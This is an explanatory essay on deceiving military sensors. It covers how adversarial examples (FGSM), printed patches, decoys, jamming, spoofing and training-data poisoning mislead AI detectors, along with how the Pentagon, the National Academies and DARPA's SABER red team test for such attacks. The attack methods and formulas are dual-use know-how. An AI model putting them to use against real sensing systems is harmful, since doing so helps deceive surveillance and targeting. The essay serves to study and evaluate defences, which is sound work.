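# Deceiving military sensors with physical objects and signals, and how this differs from digital attacks

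## Where physical and digital attacks enter a sensing system

Military sensor deception means causing an opponent's cameras, radars or radio receivers to report something false. Long before computers existed, armies used camouflage paint, dummy tanks and fake radio traffic to mislead people who were looking at photographs or listening on headphones. Software now does much of the first review, because sensors collect far more data than people can examine. This software makes its own mistakes, some of which seem very strange to people.

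A physical attack changes the scene, or the signals a sensor receives, before the sensor has recorded any data. A digital attack alters the data afterwards, which requires access to a file, a network or a device. For example, an attacker could paint a pattern on a truck's roof before it is photographed, or edit the truck out of the photograph later. Either kind of attack can produce a false negative, which is a real object that the system misses, or a false positive, which is a report of something that is absent or is not what it seems. A decoy, such as an inflatable tank, is meant to cause a false positive. In attacks on radio receivers, jamming drowns out a signal, while spoofing supplies a false one that the receiver accepts. For instance, a spoofer may imitate the timed signals that a satellite navigation (GNSS) receiver, such as a GPS receiver, uses to work out its position.

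### From reflected light to a commander's screen

When an enemy drone photographs a truck parked at the edge of a field, the truck's paint absorbs some of the sunlight and reflects the rest. Part of the reflected light travels up through the haze to the drone's lens, which focuses it on a chip that converts it into electric charge. The camera's electronics then convert the charge into numbers. In the common 8-bit format, each pixel gets a whole number from 0 to 255. An intruder has no file to edit until these numbers exist.

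From here on everything is data. The drone compresses the image and transmits it to a ground station, which stores it. A detector, which is software that finds and labels objects in sensor data, draws a box around the truck and attaches a label and a score. Most detectors are trained neural networks. If the score passes a threshold, the system passes the report on. Other software may combine it with reports from a radar or a radio intercept into one estimate, a step called sensor fusion. An analyst may check the result. Then a mark appears on a commander's screen, and someone decides whether to fire, look again or do nothing. The steps from scene to decision make up the sensing chain.

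*Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) places physical attacks before camera imaging and digital attacks after it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) draws the same line between real-world signals and pixel values. A physical attacker can alter the target itself, such as a truck, its surroundings, the air or radio path between it and the sensor, or the camera lens, where a transparent film can distort every picture the camera takes. Digital attacks can enter almost immediately after imaging. One attack listed in *Safety in Embodied AI* intercepts the camera's data before the computer's operating system has processed it.

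Other sensors have the same chain except for its first step. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out its own pulses and combines the echoes it collects along a flight path into a detailed image of the ground, so its "scene" includes anything on the ground that reflects or emits radar energy. For a radio receiver, the scene is whatever radio signals reach it.

Some attacks are close to the line between physical and digital. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks that alter objects from attacks that exploit the physics of the sensor's hardware. In one example of the second kind, sound waves disturb the motion sensors that stabilise a camera, which blurs the picture. In another, electromagnetic interference in the camera's circuits leaves coloured strips across the image. The sound attack is clearly physical. The interference acts after the light has become an electric signal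 and before the image is processed, but it also counts as physical because the attacker needs no access to a file, network or device. Sahu and colleagues tested both attacks, along with a digital one, on two self-driving programs in a simulator, and driving scores fell by as much as 99%. They produced the blur and the strips by altering the simulated images, so the tests measured how such distortions would affect a driving program, but not how hard they are to cause on a moving vehicle.

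Papers do not all classify attacks the same way, which matters when comparing their results. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on self-driving cars, groups printed patches and false radar signals as "input-level" attacks because both act before processing. It also divides attacks by attack surface, separating those that alter objects from those that interfere with the sensor.

An error early in the chain may grow as it passes through later stages, or it may die out. *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) describes how perception in autonomous vehicles feeds planning and control with little human oversight, and how a mistake can grow along the way. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) recounts earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss its object more than 70% of the time but had no effect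 on the complete driving system, which also included tracking, planning and control. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) concludes that researchers should evaluate the whole surveillance pipeline rather than the detector alone. None of these works concerns a military system, but the reasoning carries over, since a tracker that stores a truck's position from a second ago can keep following it through many missed frames.

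### The fast gradient sign method

Most digital attacks on detectors rest on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has calculated to make a trained model give a wrong answer. The simplest recipe comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who named it the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, x' is the altered image, and L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. During training, engineers adjust the model's internal weights to lower the loss, whereas the attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise it. The gradient ∇L gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction of that rate, as plus or minus one, and ε sets how much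 each pixel changes. Every pixel therefore changes by the same small amount, in the direction that raises the loss.

A linear detector makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values (a 100-by-100 image, with brightness running from 0 to 1) by a weight, adds up the products, and reports a vehicle when the total score is positive. Let the average absolute weight be 0.1. An attacker who wants to hide the vehicle darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by only 0.001 on average. Together they come to

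change in score = −0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = −10

If the detector turns its score into a probability with the usual logistic curve, an attack that shifts the score by 10, from +5 to −5, lowers the probability of a vehicle from 99.3% to 0.7%. The attack changes no pixel by more than two or three steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect because the pushes up and down largely cancel. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.1, random changes of 0.01 typically leave a net shift of about 0.1, a hundredth of what the calculated pattern achieves. Doubling the number of pixels doubles the calculated pattern's shift without making any single change larger, and Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this. In one of their tests, the attack raised the error rate of a simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s from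 1.6% to 99%. The changes were large, a quarter of the brightness range, but people can still read digits altered that much. With a much bigger network and a photograph, a change the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image was enough to alter the label.

Deep networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how far the linear account explains their failures. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks behave linearly enough near an image for the account to hold. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found evidence against it. An image and its adversarial version lay in different linear regions of the network, and the network's response bent more often along the attack direction than along a random one. The worked example is best read as showing how many tiny changes can add up. The method does make deep networks fail, but the example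 does not settle why.

### Why the method needs the pixels

The shift of 10 depends on each of 10,000 signs landing on its own pixel. An adversary who paints a truck can't control which pixels record each spot of paint, because the spots move in the image whenever the drone moves. The paint also can't change the many pixels that show grass and road.

In the linear example, suppose the lens blurs the picture so that each pixel records the average of a two-by-two block of the intended pattern, and neighbouring weights have unrelated signs. On average, only a quarter of the pattern's effect remains, so the score falls from 5 to 2.5 instead of to −5, and the detector still gives a 92% probability of a vehicle. If the pattern shifts sideways by one pixel, the expected effect is zero. The weights of real detectors are less random, so the actual loss would be smaller. Still, Wei and colleagues describe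 the same obstacle, noting that digital perturbations tend to be faint and cover the whole image, and that a camera hardly captures them.

*Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, a 2024 paper by Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes an entirely digital attack on a vehicle detector. The researchers trained YOLOv3, a widely used detector, on public footage of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank and a pickup truck, at distances of 1,000 to 4,500 metres. Using full knowledge of that detector, they then calculated a single faint overlay for the entire frame that changed no pixel by more than 8 steps out of 255. They applied the overlay directly to the recorded frames.

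They measured the result in mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a detector finds objects and falls when it makes false reports. On daytime thermal images the score fell from 0.55 to 0.07, although they had calculated the overlay only from footage at 1,500 metres and applied it at seven other distances. Randomly shuffling the overlay's pixels shrank the average reduction from 89% to 16%. Random noise of equal strength lowered the score by less than 1%.

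The overlay worked on vehicles it wasn't calculated from, but was much less effective across camera types. When calculated from two vehicle types and tested on the other seven, it reduced the daytime thermal score from 0.62 to 0.02. But an overlay made for daytime thermal images reduced the score on visible-light images by only 29%, and one made for visible light reduced the daytime thermal score by only 7%. Even an attacker with access to the network would therefore need to know which type of camera the aircraft was carrying.

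Attackers who must work through the camera's lens use coarser methods. The best known is the adversarial patch, a localized, calculated pattern that someone can print and place in the scene. Designers make the patch large and bold and test it against many simulated views as they calculate it, so that some of its effect survives changes in distance and angle.

### What the attacker has to know

The formula requires a gradient, which depends on the model's weights. The designer of a white-box attack has full knowledge of the target model, while the designer of a black-box attack has no access to it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also uses "black-box" for attackers who can send inputs to the model and read its answers. Attackers are more likely to have that kind of access to a commercial web service than to a detector inside an enemy headquarters. Without it, the attacker trains a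 substitute model, calculates an attack on the substitute, and relies on the attack also working on the real target, which is called transfer.

Researchers also say that an attack transfers when a pattern designed on a computer still works after it has been printed and photographed. An attack that transfers between models can fail to transfer in this second sense.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured on a small scale how much secrecy protects a detector. They trained a simple network that sorted tiny colour photographs into ten categories with 73% accuracy, then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method under five assumptions about the attacker's knowledge.

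| What the attacker knew | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and network design | 10% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Blind guessing among ten categories would score 10%, so even the least informed attacker made the model nearly useless. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the training images of the attacker's substitute model to imitate a different sensor, accuracy after the attack rose by only 2 points, to 20%. They suspect that the uniformity of the photographs helped the attacker, since a substitute trained on such data comes out much like the original. A larger limitation is that every attacker in the table could edit every pixel. The experiment therefore measures how much knowledge of the model helps someone who already has that access, and it shows that secrecy about the model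 is a weak defence against such an attacker.

Evidence on transfer is thinner for sensors other than cameras. According to *SoK*, black-box attacks in the self-driving literature largely target cameras, while attacks on radar and laser rangefinders mostly assume white-box knowledge.

### The two kinds compared

| | Physical attack | Digital attack |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The scene, or the signals on their way to the sensor | The data stream, file, network or device |
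| Control over distance and angle | Little; the opponent decides where the sensor flies | Not needed; the edit applies to whatever frame arrives |
| Precision | Coarse; lens, light and distance distort the pattern | Exact, down to one step in one pixel |
| Visibility to people | Often conspicuous, because the camera has to capture it | Can escape an untrained eye |
| Persistence | Lasts while the object stays in place, but its effect varies with every view | Lasts while access lasts and the software stays the same |
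| Traces left | An object that others can photograph or seize | Statistical marks in the data, and perhaps evidence of the break-in |
| What the defender can repair | The detector, by retraining; the recorded scene stays false | The access route, the detector and, if a clean copy survives, the data |

Digital attacks look stronger than physical ones on almost every row of the table except the first, but they may still be detected. Van Lier and colleagues expect that trained operators might notice their overlay. The overlay also adds fine detail that real camera optics may not produce, which can show up in a frequency analysis or make a compressed file larger. A feed in which the detector suddenly finds no people or vehicles would also look odd.

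Zhang and colleagues say that updating a model against a specific attack is often trivial once someone has discovered the attack. They estimate that developing patches and countermeasures takes days to weeks, rolling out a software update takes hours, and training personnel takes weeks. They give no comparable figure for discovering the attack, since that depends on luck and on how often people make spot checks.

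### Would an intruder bother to hide a truck?

Zhang and colleagues studied a hypothetical contest in which one side searches for a valuable asset with cameras, SAR and radio intercepts, and the other side tries to hide it. A digital attack changes pixels or signals before the software reads them, so the hiding side would first have to break into the searching side's network. It could then quietly tamper with the data and stay inside, but it could also launch more destructive attacks. The researchers therefore assumed that the hiding side would attack physically, using stickers, paint or reflective surfaces against the cameras and radar, and altered transmissions against the radio receivers.

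This is a sensible choice of what to study, but it does not show that digital deception will not happen, because that conclusion holds only if the intruder prefers destruction. Owners notice a dead network within minutes, but they may go on for days trusting a working picture that omits one launcher. An adversary who only needs to move that launcher might well choose to alter the picture. The report does not rule this out. Its endnotes describe digital manipulation as a large attack surface for AI systems and say that the study did not assess it because it requires a cyberattack.

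In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States argue that, if an attacker has cyber access, cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematically calculated ones. An intruder can slow the model down, flood its users with false positives, or change the model's weights directly, all of which seem less laborious than computing a gradient for each image.

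*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports that actual attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems. In one of its cases, which NIST also describes, a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain, and the researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of optimisation. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, which surveyed 271 industrial practitioners, likewise found that research often assumes attackers have access to information they would seldom have. All of this evidence is civilian, and the methods of fraudsters are an unreliable guide to those of states. A fraudster can easily try many variations and keep whatever works, whereas an army may get only one attempt but have a laboratory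 to prepare it.

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Smith and Ingram expect an intruder to depend on the fast gradient sign method. They disagree about whether the AI component is worth targeting at all, which depends on what the intruder wants.

Van Lier and colleagues assess the likelihood of a break-in by considering separately what an adversary needs to calculate their attack and to deliver it. Calculating it requires full access to the model, which an adversary might get from an insider at a partner organisation, by theft over a network, by interception while several parties train a model jointly, or by taking apart captured hardware. Delivering it requires only access to the model's input, which could come through software updates, the supply chain or maintenance. Without giving numbers, they judge the probability of success generally low, because military systems have layers of encryption,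 access control and physical security, but the possible consequences severe.

Breaking into a sensing system's network takes a specialised service and some luck, but any ground unit with paint, netting or a transmitter can attempt a physical attack, even against a drone or satellite whose network it could not enter.

### Exploiting the model and exploiting the sensor

Some physical attacks exploit the trained model. Zhang and colleagues mention a 3D-printed turtle whose surface pattern led image software to label it a rifle. The camera recorded the turtle accurately, but the software misclassified it. Other physical attacks exploit the physics of the sensor, so that the recording itself is misleading. Zhang and colleagues write that a suitable radio emitter could place noise or false information anywhere in a SAR image, which could mislead both people and software. They see no operational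 reason for an adversary to limit itself to noise that would mislead only a model. However, they did not test emitters, and they note that the technique requires very accurate tracking of the radar.

A trained analyst can provide a rough test of whether an attack exploited the model or the deception is in the recorded data. If the analyst finds a truck in the data that the detector missed, the attack exploited the model. If the analyst misses it too, the deception is in the recording. Decoys and ordinary camouflage mostly belong to this second group. A camera records colour and outline but not what is underneath, so a good dummy tank produces the same picture as a real one. The test also applies to digital attacks. A faint overlay misleads only the model, while an intruder who cleanly erases the truck from the image also misleads anyone who views it.

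Retraining can teach a detector to handle a pattern that exploited its weights, but it cannot recover information the sensor never recorded. To get that information, the defender needs to observe the scene again from a different angle or with a different kind of sensor.

The philosopher David Danks, writing in IEEE Spectrum, argues that attacks on the model typically don't affect human observers, and he recommends keeping humans involved wherever possible. But he adds that intelligence systems collect too much for people to review, and that some sensors now do part of the processing on board and may not keep the original image for a person to check.

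In the contest that Zhang and colleagues imagine, analysts can examine only a small share of the feeds, and they review the detector's positive reports. An analyst can therefore reject a false positive, such as a turtle labelled as a rifle. A hidden truck generates no report, so nobody opens the image, where a person would have found the truck.

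## Why armed forces expect deception and how they test for it

If analysts open only the images that a detector flags, an army that hides its launchers from the detector also hides them from the analysts. It has a strong reason to try, because an opponent who finds the launchers will probably attack them. The army also controls much of what the opponent's sensors record, including where it parks the launchers, what it covers them with and when their crews use the radio. Netting, paint and dummy vehicles are cheap and don't require breaking into the opponent's computer systems, and if one trick fails, the army can try another.

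### Deception compared with bad weather

Detectors also fail when nobody is attacking them. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a report on testing AI for the US Air Force, gives several examples. A model with no training data from freezing weather will be inaccurate in the cold. Dirt on a sensor, gradual changes in a landscape, or an update to the sensor's software can slowly degrade a model's performance. Such failures can be serious, but natural conditions don't target a detector's weaknesses as an attacker would.

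Suppose that a detector misses a parked truck in 1% of all combinations of paint, netting, background and viewing angle. Testers who sample these combinations at random will measure a reliability of 99%. If conditions in the field also vary at random, the detector will miss about one truck in a hundred. But an opponent who discovers one of the bad combinations can use it on every truck. If the opponent has a good copy of the detector and tries combinations at random, the chance of finding at least one that works in n attempts is

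1 − 0.99ⁿ

This comes to 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. The numbers are invented, and a real truck may not look like the simulated one. They still show why an average failure rate is a poor guide to the threat from an enemy, even though it is a reasonable guide to the effects of bad weather.

In war, the side using decoys seldom has a copy of the enemy's detector, but it does get feedback. A missile that lands on a dummy launcher is good evidence that the dummy works. In *Like Moths to a False Flame* (2025), Captain Paul Dolan, who trains US Army intelligence staff, recommends judging deception by what the enemy does, since those actions reveal what it believes.

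### Radar strips over Hamburg and tanks in Kosovo

On the night of 24 July 1943, British bombers on their way to Hamburg dropped bundles of metal-coated paper strips, code-named Window. The strips were about half the wavelength of the main German gun-laying and night-fighter radars, which made them reflect radio energy very strongly for their size. German operators saw thousands of false echoes and could not pick out the bombers. Britain lost 12 of 791 aircraft, far fewer than usual for such a raid.

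British commanders had delayed using the strips for more than a year because they feared that German bombers would copy them. German researchers had made the same discovery, and their leaders had kept it secret for the same reason. After Hamburg, the German air force sent up fighters whose pilots searched for bombers by eye. It also introduced an airborne radar with a much longer wavelength, which made the original strips much less effective. In July 1944 a German crew mistakenly landed an aircraft carrying one of these radars in England. The British examined the radar and began using longer strips against it. Testing German radar in every kind of weather in June 1943 would not have predicted any of this.

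It is hard to tell from the reported tank losses how well decoys worked in the Kosovo war of 1999, although the war is often cited as a triumph of decoys. NATO aircraft bombed Yugoslav forces for 78 days, mostly from high altitude, while the Yugoslavs hid their vehicles and set out dummy tanks and guns. In June the Pentagon put Yugoslav losses at about 120 tanks. In September General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, lowered the figure to 93. Newsweek reported in May 2000 that US Air Force investigators who searched the ground had found only 14.

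The gap between 120 and 14 does not measure how many bombs the decoys drew, because pilots may have hit the same tank twice or reported a truck as a tank, and Clark's staff argued that Yugoslav troops had hauled wrecks away before the investigators arrived. Even after the war, NATO could not agree on what its aircraft had hit, and a commander who can't distinguish a destroyed tank from a destroyed dummy can't judge how well the enemy's deception is working.

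### Deception in current military doctrine

Armies also expect deception because they practise it themselves. US Army doctrine, as Dolan summarises it, defines deception as action meant to mislead enemy decision-makers about one's capabilities, intentions and operations. Dolan separates physical deception, such as false positions and decoys, from technical deception, which imitates a real unit's radio emissions, though both are physical rather than digital attacks.

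Dolan describes how an enemy modelled on Russia or China would find and attack a command post. Radio receivers locate the post's emissions, a drone flies over to confirm the target, and artillery fires. A decoy command post therefore needs both convincing radio emissions and a convincing appearance from the air. At the US Army's National Training Center in California, a regiment that plays the enemy uses this sequence against visiting brigades, with real receivers and a large drone. Dolan argues that battalions could build decoys largely from broken or surplus equipment. The article doesn't report how often decoys have deceived the regiment.

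Statistics on the benefits of deception are scarce. *Thinking Through Deception on the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Posey and Zesinger, 2025) cites the historian Barton Whaley, who compared casualties in 124 battles between 1914 and 1969.

| What the attackers used or achieved | Defenders' casualties per attacking casualty |
|---|---|
| Neither deception nor surprise | 1.1 |
| Deception without surprise | 1.3 |
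| Surprise without deception | 2.0 |
| Both | 6.3 |

Deception that surprises no one is barely better than no deception. Whaley also estimated that deception has at least an 80% chance of producing surprise, which would make it worth attempting. But these were battles, not experiments, and a commander who had time to plan a deception probably also had time to plan the rest of the attack. The figure of 6.3 therefore likely reflects some of the effects of good preparation as well as those of deception.

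Posey and Zesinger, officers on the US Army War College faculty, distinguish deception that leaves the enemy unsure what to believe from deception that makes the enemy confident of something false. Their example of the second kind is Operation Bolo in 1967. North Vietnamese MiG-21 fighters had been intercepting American F-105 bombers, which were heavily loaded, were less agile and flew predictable routes. Colonel Robin Olds sent F-4 fighters in their place. The F-4 crews copied the F-105s' radio chatter and procedures, and their aircraft carried the jamming pods normally fitted to F-105s. When the MiGs came up to attack, the Americans shot down seven of them without losing an aircraft.

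The North Vietnamese radars and radio receivers worked properly and detected real aircraft, but their operators misjudged what those aircraft were because they relied on their experience of earlier flights. A detector trained on months of those earlier flights might well have made the same mistake.

Drones now give armies another way to do this. *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, October 2026) reported that deception was becoming a primary task for uncrewed vehicles in the Army's new concept of operations. The concept shows what the Army intends to do, but not whether it works. The think tank CSIS had already argued in *Why the Army Needs Deception Groups* that the Army should revive its "ghost armies", units that imitate other units, because cheap surveillance and cheap drones expose ground troops wherever they fight. *The Future of Deception in War* (2025),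 a study of lessons from Ukraine, lists uncrewed systems and AI among six technologies that are changing deception, but finds that existing US and NATO planning principles remain useful. An army that plans to use deception has reason to expect it from its opponents.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect in January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending, and it is unclear whether the department has issued it since.

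Under the 2023 text, testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon works "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The definition of failure covers any loss of intended function, from causes such as jamming, spoofing, decoys, coding errors and cyberattacks, so a missile that hits a dummy tank has failed even if it steered perfectly. The armed services must also design weapons that use AI to withstand "adversarial attacks and spoofing".

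Two further rules take account of an enemy that learns. Testers must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms on new input data. An autonomous weapon that needed approval from senior officials must also be approved again if the countermeasures that the department expects from opponents change substantially.

The directive does not specify how many countermeasures testers must try or how often the weapon must succeed. Testing against an adaptive adversary requires someone to see which decoys failed and come back with better ones, so it isn't enough for the weapon to reject ten decoys chosen in advance. The directive lets the department's testing offices decide how much of this adaptive testing to do.

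It also covers only weapons, so it excludes an unarmed reconnaissance drone and its detector, even when another unit fires at whatever the drone reports. An opponent could therefore deceive a part of the operation that these testing rules don't cover. *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating a kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would require changing the official definition.

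### The National Academies on attacks and defences

The National Academies chapter considers a break-in the most likely danger to military AI. It finds that most published attacks assume unimpeded access to the model, and judges such attacks unlikely to be practical against fielded Air Force systems with ordinary protections. Smith and Ingram similarly hold that an intruder has easier options than calculating an adversarial example.

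But good network security does not stop an adversary from using camouflage, concealment and deception, and an attack designed on an accessible model may transfer to a protected one. The committee therefore recommended research with two kinds of red team, a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses. One would use camouflage and similar methods without breaching the network, and the other would try to break in and then attack the AI.

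Physical deception can also affect detectors trained later. Armed forces retrain their models on images from the field, and an opponent can arrange what those images contain. If dummy tanks enter the training set labelled "tank", the next detector will learn to report dummies as tanks. The committee lists this kind of poisoning among the possible effects of physical deception. The image files would be authentic, so checking them for tampering would not expose the problem.

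The committee was fairly pessimistic about defences. It found that improving a model's resistance to attack often lowers its ordinary performance, that nobody understands this trade-off well even on standard test images, and that defences built against known attacks don't work against new ones. It asked the Air Force to fund research into the trade-off, using both known and novel attacks. It also found that how attacks affect people and AI working together was poorly understood. This is a large gap, because people often propose a human check as the remedy.

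A detector's threshold for reporting an object affects whether decoys or camouflage will work better against it. The committee notes that a targeting system may need high precision, meaning that few of its reports are wrong, while a surveillance system may need high recall, meaning that it misses few real objects. Raising the threshold to reject more decoys will usually make the detector miss more camouflaged trucks. An opponent who can guess the setting can choose the deception more likely to work.

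The committee also suggests considering "battle reserve" models. It doesn't explain the term, but these are presumably models an air force would keep unused until a war so that opponents could not study them beforehand. Britain kept Window in reserve for much the same reason.

### SABER's red team

The US military's research agency, DARPA, is trying to build a red team of this sort in a programme called SABER. The programme's manager presented its hypothesis to potential contractors in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025). The hypothesis is that a red team that combines physical, adversarial AI, cyber and electronic warfare methods can assess AI-enabled battlefield systems more effectively than a team without them. Electronic warfare here means using radio energy against an opponent's equipment, for example by jamming.

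Bastian's slides show eight places to attack, from the environment that supplies the training images to the feed that reaches the finished model. An enemy could manipulate the scene or the sensor, break into a database, or alter the model itself. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian complains that earlier work focused too much on the model. Only attacks that affect the AI count under the programme. Using a radio or network attack to corrupt what a drone's AI receives would count, but cutting the drone's control link would not by itself.

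The red team is to attack two existing systems, a ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain and a rotary-wing drone.

| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Planned sensors | Optical and thermal cameras, GPS, lidar (a laser rangefinder), radar and a vegetation index | Optical camera, with thermal optional |
| Lighting | Daylight and its own lights | Ambient light only |
| Movement | Constrained, on fairly predictable paths | Free in three dimensions, approaching from any direction |
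| What the red team tries to reduce | Average speed | Rate of completed missions |

The vegetation index compares how strongly a surface reflects red and near-infrared light, which helps a vehicle distinguish grass it can drive through from a rock it can't. A printed pattern has to work from more directions against the drone, even though the drone looks like the easier target because it has fewer sensors. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA tells bidders that the red team will have to consider effects on several sensors. When one bidder asked whether the drone would really lack GPS, DARPA replied only that the sensors listed were examples.

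The red team will work with four levels of access: white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box. Gray-box testers know part of the model. The FAQ doesn't define hidden-box, but the bidder who asked about access called it "no box", so these testers presumably can't send the system inputs and see its outputs. Comparing the four levels would show how much an enemy gains from stealing a model, and the tests would use a real vehicle instead of the small photographs that Zhang and colleagues used. DARPA also expects the team to gain whatever access an attack needs, for example by hacking a sensor or placing a patch in the scene. It plans to vary how conspicuous the attacks are.

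### How SABER scores an attack

The programme measures the red team's effectiveness, R, as

R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled to a common range, and the three weights θ add up to one. If a vehicle that normally averages 10 metres per second slows to 4 under attack, P is 0.4. With T and C both at 0.5 and equal weights, R is about 2.1. Halving T and C raises R to 3.3, although the attack slows the vehicle no more than before.

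Including cost and time is sensible, because an enemy will prefer a deception that is cheap and quick to prepare. For the drone, however, Bastian's slides give the measure under attack as the mission failure rate. Taken literally, this means the team would score lower for causing more failures. The formula makes sense only if P compares success rates with and without the attack.

The team's targets are to raise R by 10%, 20% and 40% over its first result in three later experiments. Reaching them would show improvement but wouldn't confirm the hypothesis, because a team that attacks the same vehicle four times in nine months would probably improve anyway. Testing the hypothesis would require comparison with a second team that doesn't use the combined methods, and the published metric doesn't include one.

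The 24-month plan allows four months for preparation, nine for the ground vehicle, nine for the drone and two to finish. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced in May that it had won a two-year, $4 million SABER contract to develop physical attack techniques and take part in field tests. If the schedule runs from about that date, the ground exercises would have begun around September 2026 and last until mid-2027. No results appear to be public as of early December 2026, and they may remain hidden after the exercises because the programme is classified Secret and DARPA must approve any publication.

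In the FAQ, one bidder identified the ground vehicle as RACER, DARPA's project for fast off-road driving. DARPA has since completed RACER's eighth and final experiment, at the National Training Center. The experiment tested how well the vehicle perceives difficult terrain, not how well it copes with terrain an enemy has altered to mislead it.

### What DARPA's 2025 statement covers

Bastian's slides also state that adversarial AI attacks have "not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". DARPA's *SABER*, the programme's web page, says the same of poisoned training data, adversarial patches and model theft. It says that researchers usually test these attacks in simulations or in physical settings far more controlled than a battlefield. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that most demonstrations gave researchers complete control over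 the data and access to the model's inner workings. RAND's field test of printed patches on a Jeep was also an experiment, not a military operation.

The statement doesn't mean that such attacks fail in the field. DARPA itself concludes that the risks remain largely unknown. According to the slides, no operational red-teaming of military AI existed, so few people had been in a position to find out. A public statement also can't rule out secret tests or attacks that the victims never noticed. Bastian was asking companies to help fill a gap and had some reason to emphasise it, although the gap seems real.

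The lack of battlefield evidence for adversarial patches is also irrelevant to older kinds of deception. Window and Operation Bolo worked in combat against radars and radio receivers that had no trained model to exploit. A dummy tank that misleads a detector because it looks like a tank is the same kind of deception, since it would mislead a person too. SABER's red team may well use such methods, since one of Bastian's slides illustrates attacks on an infrared target-recognition system with a decoy and a camouflaged vehicle. Decoys, jamming and spoofing are already recognised causes of failure for weapons covered by Directive 3000.09, so the lack of evidence for patches doesn't justify leaving those causes out of a weapon's tests.

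## The RAND test of printed patches on a Jeep

Researchers at RAND tested outdoors whether adversarial patches could hide a vehicle from an aircraft's detector. They fixed printed patterns to a Jeep, drove it around a property in the California desert and filmed it from a drone. Patches that had badly impaired the detectors in tests on a computer had little or no effect once printed. The team finished its research in August 2021 and published it in 2022, so this was an early test, and the detectors are now old. It is still useful because the likely causes of the failure have more to do with cameras and distances than with those particular detectors.

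### How a patch is calculated

A patch has to work through a camera whose position the attacker doesn't choose. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, proposed a method called expectation over transformation, which simulates many views of an object and searches for a pattern that works well across them on average. For a patch meant to hide a vehicle, it can be written as

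P* = arg min_P E[C(A(P, x, t))]

P is the patch, a grid of colours. x is a photograph from a collection of scenes, and t is a randomly chosen set of viewing conditions, such as size, angle and brightness. A pastes the patch into the photograph as the patch would look under those conditions. C is the detector's highest confidence for any object in the resulting image, and E is the average of C over all the photographs and conditions. "Arg min" means that P* is the patch with the lowest average.

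The software samples views because no computer can try them all. At each step it picks a photograph and a set of conditions, pastes in the current patch, runs the detector and shifts the patch's colours slightly in the direction that lowers C. Over many thousands of steps, shifts that help in most views add up, while those that help in only one view tend to cancel out.

Suppose one pattern lowers the detector's confidence from 0.9 to 0.1 at one distance but has no effect at two others, so the average confidence is 0.63. A second pattern lowers the confidence to 0.5 at all three distances. The method selects the second pattern because its average is lower, even though the first works better at one distance.

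This work produced the turtle that software labelled a rifle. Of 100 photographs taken from many sides, the software labelled 82 as a rifle, 16 as some other wrong object and 2 as a turtle. But the simulated camera distance had varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, which changes the turtle's apparent size by about a fifth. Athalye and colleagues say the method guarantees nothing outside the conditions the designer chose to simulate.

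Simulating more conditions does not always improve a patch either. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, calculated patches for car roofs with and without simulated rain, snow and fog. In digital tests on one street, the patch calculated without weather lowered the detector's scores by 71% on average, compared with 60% for the one calculated with weather. The patch calculated without weather also worked better on test images with simulated weather. Du and colleagues could not explain this.

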